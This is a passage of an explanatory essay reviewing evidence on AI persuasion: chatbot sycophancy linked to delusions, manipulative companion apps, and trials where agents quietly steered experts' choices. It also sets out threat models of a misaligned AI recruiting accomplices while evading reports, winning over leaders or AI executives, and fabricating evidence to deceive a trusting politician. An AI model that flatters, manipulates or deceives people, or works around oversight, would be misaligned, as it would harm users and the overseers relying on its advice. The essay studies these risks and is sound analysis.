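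These are some of the best available records of text contributing to serious harm, but they can't show how common such harm is or what caused it. All 19 people or their families had come forward because something had gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. Few participants gave their age, and the records include no diagnoses. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who would have talked for hours anyway may have been more likely to fall in love.

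### How often it happens

Two AI companies have published rates from their own data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for users active in a given week. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values, and for signs that this had already happened.

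| What the company counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | Weekly users | 0.07% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| Severe risk that the chatbot would distort the user's view of reality (Sharma and colleagues) | Conversations | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief (Sharma and colleagues) | Conversations | 0.048% |
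| Signs that the user had acted against their own values (Sharma and colleagues) | Conversations | 0.018% |

These small percentages apply to large numbers of users and conversations. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users was 560,000 people. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.018% would be 18,000 a day.

In the conversations behind the last two rows, some people had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them, and had ended relationships or sent angry accusations because of this. Most still believed it. Others had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote. They regretted it immediately, and some told Claude, "It wasn't me."

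The problem rarely started with Claude. In the most common pattern, a user suggested something, Claude agreed too readily, and the user built on that agreement. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual, so training a chatbot to earn such ratings could make the problem worse.

Sharma and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound, because people may never go back and tell the chatbot that they regret following its advice. They examined each conversation separately, so they also could not detect someone's beliefs shifting a little in each of 90 conversations.

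### Cause or prior vulnerability?

OpenAI's figure doesn't show that ChatGPT makes half a million people mentally ill every week. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which among 800 million people would be about 2.7 million, before counting anyone with bipolar disorder. Many people with these illnesses presumably use ChatGPT, and some will show symptoms while they do. A rate of 0.07% would therefore be unsurprising even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

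Rare conditions are also hard to count. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those false alarms alone would come to 0.05% of users, which is most of the reported rate. OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false alarms to catch real cases.

But even when someone was already ill, the chatbot may still have contributed. Someone with a tendency towards mania might have had a mild episode if friends had questioned their ideas, but a disastrous one after three weeks of constant agreement from a chatbot. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' notes on a large number of patients, which found 38 people for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The psychiatrists had met these patients, so their judgement is more useful than a label on a chat log, but they couldn't know how each patient would have fared without the chatbot.

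Developers can change how a chatbot responds. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated grading rated 92% of the responses from an updated GPT-5 acceptable, compared with 27% for the version it replaced. If delusions among users became correspondingly rarer after such updates, that would be decent evidence that the earlier responses had contributed to them. OpenAI didn't report in its announcement whether users got better.

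### What trials of companion chatbots have found

Randomised trials can help separate a chatbot's effects from vulnerabilities its users already had. In a four-week trial published in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or by voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

These assignments made only modest differences to loneliness and emotional dependence. Whatever their group, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end. But they chose how much to use it, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

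The participants averaged about five minutes a day, or roughly two and a half hours over the whole trial. Brooks spent about 300 hours in three weeks. A trial of this size and length can show that a little daily use doesn't make most people dependent, but it provides almost no evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot all night.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, in trials with 3,532 people. Models that sought one produced more attachment, but a month of use brought no measurable benefit to psychological or social health. Because the researchers controlled how the models behaved, this is better evidence that a chatbot's behaviour causes attachment. It suggests that a company can design a chatbot to increase attachment, which would give it the trust that scammers spend weeks building.

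Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that some companion apps also respond to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting that they are about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity in the chat after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This might mean only a few extra messages, since people normally do very little at that point. Still, being able to leave is one of the main protections people have against a persuader, and these replies weaken it.

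None of these trials tested whether an attached user would do something harmful because the chatbot asked. They measured only feelings and habits.

### Any victim, or a chosen one?

The fraud and the chatbot logs show that messages on a screen can lead a person to ruin. Such messages have led people to give up their savings and may have contributed to deaths.

These frauds are much weaker evidence that a persuader could ruin a particular person. Fraudsters succeed largely by choosing whom to pursue, and they drop most people early, much as the church workshops lost nine guests in ten. A gang that had to take one particular accountant's savings couldn't move on if she turned out to be happily married and suspicious of strangers.

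The chatbot cases involved even less control over the outcome. ChatGPT had no plan for Brooks to write to government agencies. It encouraged him in whatever direction he was already going, and a chatbot that does this can greatly change what someone believes and does without being able to choose the result. A system with a definite aim would sometimes have to push against what the user wanted, which might make it lose its influence. But it could also plan ahead and change its approach when something wasn't working, which ChatGPT wasn't doing. We can't tell from these cases which of these differences would matter more.

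Criminals sometimes get a specific person to take a specific action. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a company's boss or supplier and asks an employee to send a payment. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about this in 2025, with average losses of about $123,000. One email can be enough, because making payments is the employee's job and the request seems to come from someone entitled to make it. The employee believes the payment is legitimate. Persuading her to knowingly send money to a thief would be a different task, and the fraud figures don't measure how often anyone manages it.

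## Would the limits hold against a far more capable system?

ChatGPT had no plan for Allan Brooks, and the gangs that do plan have only human abilities. Most people might also turn down a far more capable system with an aim of its own. Their refusal would stop it only if it needed most people to agree, or needed one particular person who always refused.

### Asking a thousand people

Suppose one person in a hundred would agree to a request, such as carrying a sealed package past a security desk. If a system asks a thousand people, on average ten will agree. If their answers are independent, the chance that they all refuse is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

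This assumes that any of the thousand could do the job. If only 20 people have keys to the building, the chance that at least one of them agrees is 18%. If the system needs a particular person's help, asking more people doesn't improve its chances.

People's answers may also not be independent, because they can share a reason to refuse. For example, a pitch might have a 10% chance of working on one person in ten and a 90% chance of working on nobody. Each person would still have a 1% chance of agreeing, but the chance that anyone in the thousand agrees would be only about 10%, because asking more people doesn't help if the pitch works on nobody. Trying many different pitches would get around most of this problem.

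Reporting is a better defence. Suppose the system asks one person at a time, 1% agree, 10% report it, and the first report ends the attempt. The chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports is 1/(1 + 10), or 9%, even if the system can ask a million people. But if the authorities act only after ten reports, the chance that somebody agrees before the tenth report is 1 − (10/11)^10, or 61%.

Real reporting rates may be low, since few victims of consumer fraud complain to any authority. People would presumably report a request to commit a crime more often than they report fraud, so a careful system would start with requests that nobody thinks are worth reporting.

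The system could also contact everyone at once, before a warning could spread. The police might still find the ten accomplices before they act, especially if the system runs on a company's computers and the company keeps records. In that case, one report could lead investigators to the other 999 conversations. A system running on stolen or rented machines would leave much less evidence.

### Influence through a few powerful people

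An AI wouldn't need to persuade large numbers of people if it could win over the right few. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay from an AI-risk forum, argues that an AI could pick several ambitious people and help them take over a country. The essay concludes that this must be possible because Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained enough power to direct whole economies. The AI wouldn't need to know in advance who would succeed. It could support many candidates, put more effort into those who made progress, and wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did.

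The essay also suggests a shorter route: winning over the head of an AI company. These executives tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone else, are biased towards things they helped create. An enormous number of people talk to their companies' models, which also write software that runs almost everywhere, so a system that influenced one or two executives could gain access to those people and that software.

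The essay began as an answer to a friend who thinks that power works like an efficient market, in which competitors have already taken the easy gains. On this view, a persuader can't take over society suddenly, the way an attacker takes over a computer, because politicians notice when a rival is gaining influence and join forces to stop it. A reader of AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, made a similar point about individuals in a comment. When something gets in the way of people's goals, they work out what it is and change their behaviour, so a persuader has to keep adapting to them.

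The famous dictators are weak evidence against this reply because they are the ones who succeeded, and the essay accepts that most people with such ambitions fail. The fact that one man came to rule Russia doesn't show that an adviser could have picked him out ten years earlier. An adviser who supported a hundred candidates at once would give a hundred people the chance to expose the plan.

Even a candidate who wins may not stay under the system's influence. The politicians who persuaded Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor thought they could control Hitler, but lost all power over him within months. A leader who owes his position to an AI might decide that he no longer needs its advice, or that the information it holds is a threat to him.

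Rivals could also have their own AI advisers. If the advisers are about equally good, more people may compete for power without any of them gaining much. This protection would disappear if one system were far ahead of the others, or if all the rivals took advice from copies of the same model.

A comment on the essay describes a more modest version of the idea that doesn't require a future dictator. Several capable people might become attached to a likeable chatbot and start doing things for it, such as introducing it to a politician or discrediting its critics. They could work together well because each trusts the chatbot, even if they would never have trusted each other. The comment adds that the young engineers and security experts who would be most useful seem less likely than others to form such attachments.

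Finding someone who already has a reason to act may be even easier. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which company leaders rejected Claude's concerns about an apparent cover-up, and Claude then coached an employee in whistleblowing.

### Advice from a system people trust

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have good reasons to believe a system that is nearly always right, so the common picture of an AI persuader as a salesman working on a reluctant customer is wrong.

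The essay's main example is a busy politician whose AI has given excellent advice for a long time. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI says that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. A think-tank report and many emails seem to confirm this, but the AI fabricated the report and wrote or promoted many of the emails. When the politician asks for the case on the other side, the AI presents the weakest arguments it can find. The essay predicts that AI will get most people to do things slightly outside what they would normally consider, but it doesn't claim that an AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

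The ceiling on persuading a rational listener, p/t, protects a man from strangers who want his pension, because he starts out thinking that hardly any of their offers are good. But suppose he acts when he is 90% sure, and 95% of his usual adviser's recommendations have turned out well. He is then already more than 90% sure that the next one is good before he hears any argument for it. The ceiling doesn't protect him, because it protects only listeners who start below their threshold. It is sensible for him to follow this adviser, but if the adviser makes a dishonest recommendation, he will follow that too.

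A randomised trial in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tested how far experts follow an AI's advice. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory service. They had to make four choices, each with two defensible answers. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

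In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent made an honest case for its side. It was instructed not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. KIberblick reports that when the agent disagreed with a position they had already taken, they switched 60% of the time. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

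The agent also favoured one side of the final recommendation, which changed the share of analysts who recommended it by 17 percentage points, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper on the trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, found that the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Four coin flips contain only four bits of information, but they had a large effect because each one settled a choice that shaped the rest of the analysis.

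Most of the analysts gave little sign of noticing the agent's influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

These analysts could reasonably accept the agent's view, because both answers to each question were reasonable. The agent was also useful. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The trial shows that an AI adviser can settle questions on which an expert has no firm opinion, but not that experts would accept advice they could recognise as bad.

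The study also had weaknesses. All 50 participants were new to farming and did the same task with invented data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 of them had started. The agent was also instructed to take sides. An agent in normal use wouldn't be, but it may still favor some options. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without those instructions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts used the agent, their conclusions could all shift in the same direction without anyone intending it.

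Advice can also steer people towards choices that profit someone else. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an ebook with the help of either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbots nearly tripled the rate at which people picked a sponsored book. Few people care deeply which of two appealing books they get, so this is another case of an adviser swaying people who had no strong preference.

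### Would people notice that the advice had gone bad?

Experts can fail to notice when a helpful system stops being reliable. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Even when the researchers asked them directly, only 37.5% said the AI had got worse.

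One group of physicians had to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, which people often recommend as a safeguard. In the final stage, when the AI's answers were all wrong, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Both groups trusted the AI too much, but they must have rejected its answer in more than half of the cases.

Expertise seems to help. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Qianou Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals think aloud while doing a data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but they finished less of it, so an organisation that rewards speed would discourage the people who check.

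People can also trust AI too little. In an older experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions less weight than they should have, and as a result did no better on average with the predictions than without them. So people don't automatically defer to AI, although AI systems have since become much more useful and people have had more practice relying on them.

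A sceptic about the politician's story can compare the AI with human technical advisers, who often have different aims from the people they advise. Many also exaggerate the threats their own field deals with. These advisers have real influence, but democracies have survived it. On this view, AI advice becomes a much bigger danger only if events move so fast that leaders can't follow them even with help from advisers who disagree.

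This reply is strong for AI systems about as capable as a good civil servant, but weaker for one that also summarises the politician's documents, filters the emails, and advises the rest of the staff. Human advisers check each other partly because they are different people with different interests, which isn't true of several copies of one model. The sceptic might also say that the problem is deference to a competent system rather than persuasion. Such deference counts as persuasion under the definition used here, but the objection does show that the system would need no special talent for rhetoric.

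Checking works better the more lies the adviser needs to tell. Suppose an independent person checks one claim in 20 and always recognises a lie. A single lie then has a 95% chance of getting through, but the chance that 50 lies all get through is 0.95^50, or 8%. Checking therefore protects much better against a long campaign of deception than against one well-chosen lie. It is also of little use against an adviser who persuades by selecting true facts, as the agent in Anthropic's trial could do.

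*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests that governments could improve the odds by not giving all the copies of a model a large shared memory, which would make it harder for the copies to keep a false story consistent. Governments could also use competing systems to look for each other's lies. This works only if the systems see the same material and have no reason to cooperate. Even then, a politician who hears two brilliant advisers contradict each other may believe whichever one they already prefer.

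### Do voice and video make a difference?

A system that can speak and show a face sends far more bits than one that can only write. Some people expect this to matter because they think tone, expression and appearance influence listeners without their noticing. A threat also sounds different coming from a large man than from a small child.

In trials so far, switching from text to a richer medium has had only a small effect on opinions. In 2021, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,609 Americans political messages either as videos or as detailed transcripts. People who watched a video were more likely to believe the event in it had really happened, but their attitudes and behaviour changed only slightly more than those of people who read the transcript. Differences in loneliness and dependence were also modest in the four-week trial that assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or by voice.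 More bandwidth apparently doesn't help much when the listener can take in only a small part of what is sent.

These trials used ordinary political clips and an ordinary assistant, so they didn't test impersonation, which may be the most dangerous use of voice and video. An accountant who doubts an emailed request for money may call her boss to check it. If a machine can answer in the boss's voice, it defeats the check without a more convincing argument. The Wittenberg result fits this, because video increased people's belief that something was real more than it increased their agreement with it.

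A persuader with a camera or microphone could also learn more about the listener. It might notice a hesitation that the listener would never type, and change the subject. How much a machine could gain from this is an open question, but knowing the listener better would help it more than being able to send more words.

### When the system can pay

A payment changes what the listener stands to gain rather than giving them a new reason to want it, so it isn't persuasion in the narrow sense. Experiments on persuasion therefore provide little evidence about what an AI with money could get people to do. Someone can accept £200 to collect a parcel without trusting the sender's values or believing anything unusual, as long as they believe the money will arrive. If the AI divides a harmful job into enough harmless-looking pieces, the people it hires may never realise what they are helping with.

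The usual obstacles to hiring people for bad purposes would remain. People charge more for risky work, some refuse at any price, and payments leave records. Human criminals still manage to hire people despite these obstacles. A system could also offer services instead of cash. A shopkeeper who would refuse a bribe might do a small favour for the assistant that handles all her orders and accounts, especially if she was afraid of losing it.

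A more capable system may also gain an advantage that people don't notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, either Claude Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku negotiated trades for people. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that Opus got better prices and that telling the models to be friendly or aggressive made little difference. People rated the fairness of their deals almost equally, at 4.06 with Haiku and 4.05 with Opus. Of 28 people who had used both models, 11 preferred the run in which Haiku represented them.

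This was a small market with a median price of $12, and the only comparison was between AI models. But more capable models still got better results in bargaining, which is a noisy social task, and the losing side didn't notice.

### Is there much room above the best humans?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They particularly have in mind teams of humans with simple automated tools, a much higher standard than one canvasser at a keyboard. They also admit that the prediction needs care, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

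Narayanan and Kapoor stress self-interest because in many tests of AI persuasion, listeners lose little or nothing by being persuaded. They cite a study that asked people whether they believed a claim, or whether they would give up a £20 bonus to charity. Many people happily give to charity, so such tests can't show whether an AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous. The same objection applies to most of the experiments described earlier.

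In the quiz by Schoenegger and colleagues, participants lost money by choosing wrong answers, and Claude talked them into wrong answers more often than human persuaders did. This is evidence against the prediction if unwitting mistakes count, although the human persuaders had no professional training and only a bonus to motivate them. If people must know that they are acting against their interests, nobody has tested the prediction. It could then easily be right, but that would be little comfort, because fraud victims almost never know that they are harming themselves.

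Narayanan and Kapoor base the prediction on the idea that some outcomes depend heavily on chance, which leaves an "irreducible error" that no amount of skill can remove. They think people are already close to this limit in persuasion. In their view, machines far outperform people mainly in fields such as chess, where speed is decisive, and speed is irrelevant in most other areas.

When the AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as the coached debaters, it did no better than they did, so its skill with each sentence was roughly at the level of the best humans. But at its normal speed the AI was well ahead, so speed mattered a great deal in written persuasion, and a machine doesn't have to slow down.

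*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that people can't tell from their own performance how much error is irreducible. Before AI, predictions of protein shapes had levelled off at about 40% accuracy. DeepMind's AlphaFold then reached about 90%, so the plateau had come from the limits of human methods rather than from irreducible error. The comparison with persuasion is imperfect, because a listener may deliberately change their behaviour to avoid being predicted, which a protein doesn't do. It is still a good reason not to treat the record of human persuaders as the upper limit on persuasion.

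Many attempts could also add up to a large effect, even if each one can achieve only a little. A casino keeps only 2.7% of the money bet on single-zero roulette, and any one bet on red is nearly a toss-up. After 10,000 equal bets on red, though, the casino has more than a 99% chance of being ahead. A persuader with a small advantage in each conversation could likewise do very well over thousands of conversations, provided that each failure did it as little harm as a lost spin does the casino.

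### Does evolution leave little to find?

A comment on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives an evolutionary reason to expect machines to surpass humans at persuasion much later than at mathematics. Our ancestors' survival depended far more on persuading other people than on doing mathematics, so human brains may be close to the best possible at persuasion but far from it at mathematics. The commenter has doubts about this argument because language models already do well on ChangeMyView.

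Evolution improves abilities only within the limits of a body. Humans and their ancestors were evolving to run for far longer than they were evolving to talk, yet a cyclist is still faster than a runner. Our ancestors argued face to face, with people they mostly knew, and each speaker had one memory and one voice. That history would not have prepared a speaker to make dozens of checkable claims in 15 minutes, or to remember a year of conversations with each of a million people. The argument from evolution is more convincing about charm and sincerity in person, where machines have not yet been shown to match a gifted human.

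The same history shaped people's wariness of strangers, which is useful against a scam text but less useful against an assistant that has helped them every day for two years and asked for nothing.

The best reason to expect the limits to hold may be that people adapt within their lifetimes, much faster than they evolve. The participants in the quiz seem to have become harder to fool within a single session, and most people now ignore emails from scammers posing as foreign princes. But adapting takes time, and someone has to notice the harm first. Reported losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud were still rising in 2025, after years of public warnings, even though victims eventually learn their money is gone. The analysts who followed Claude's coin flips had no comparable warning, because their reports looked sound and none of them suspected that anyone had chosen the agent's opinions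 in advance.
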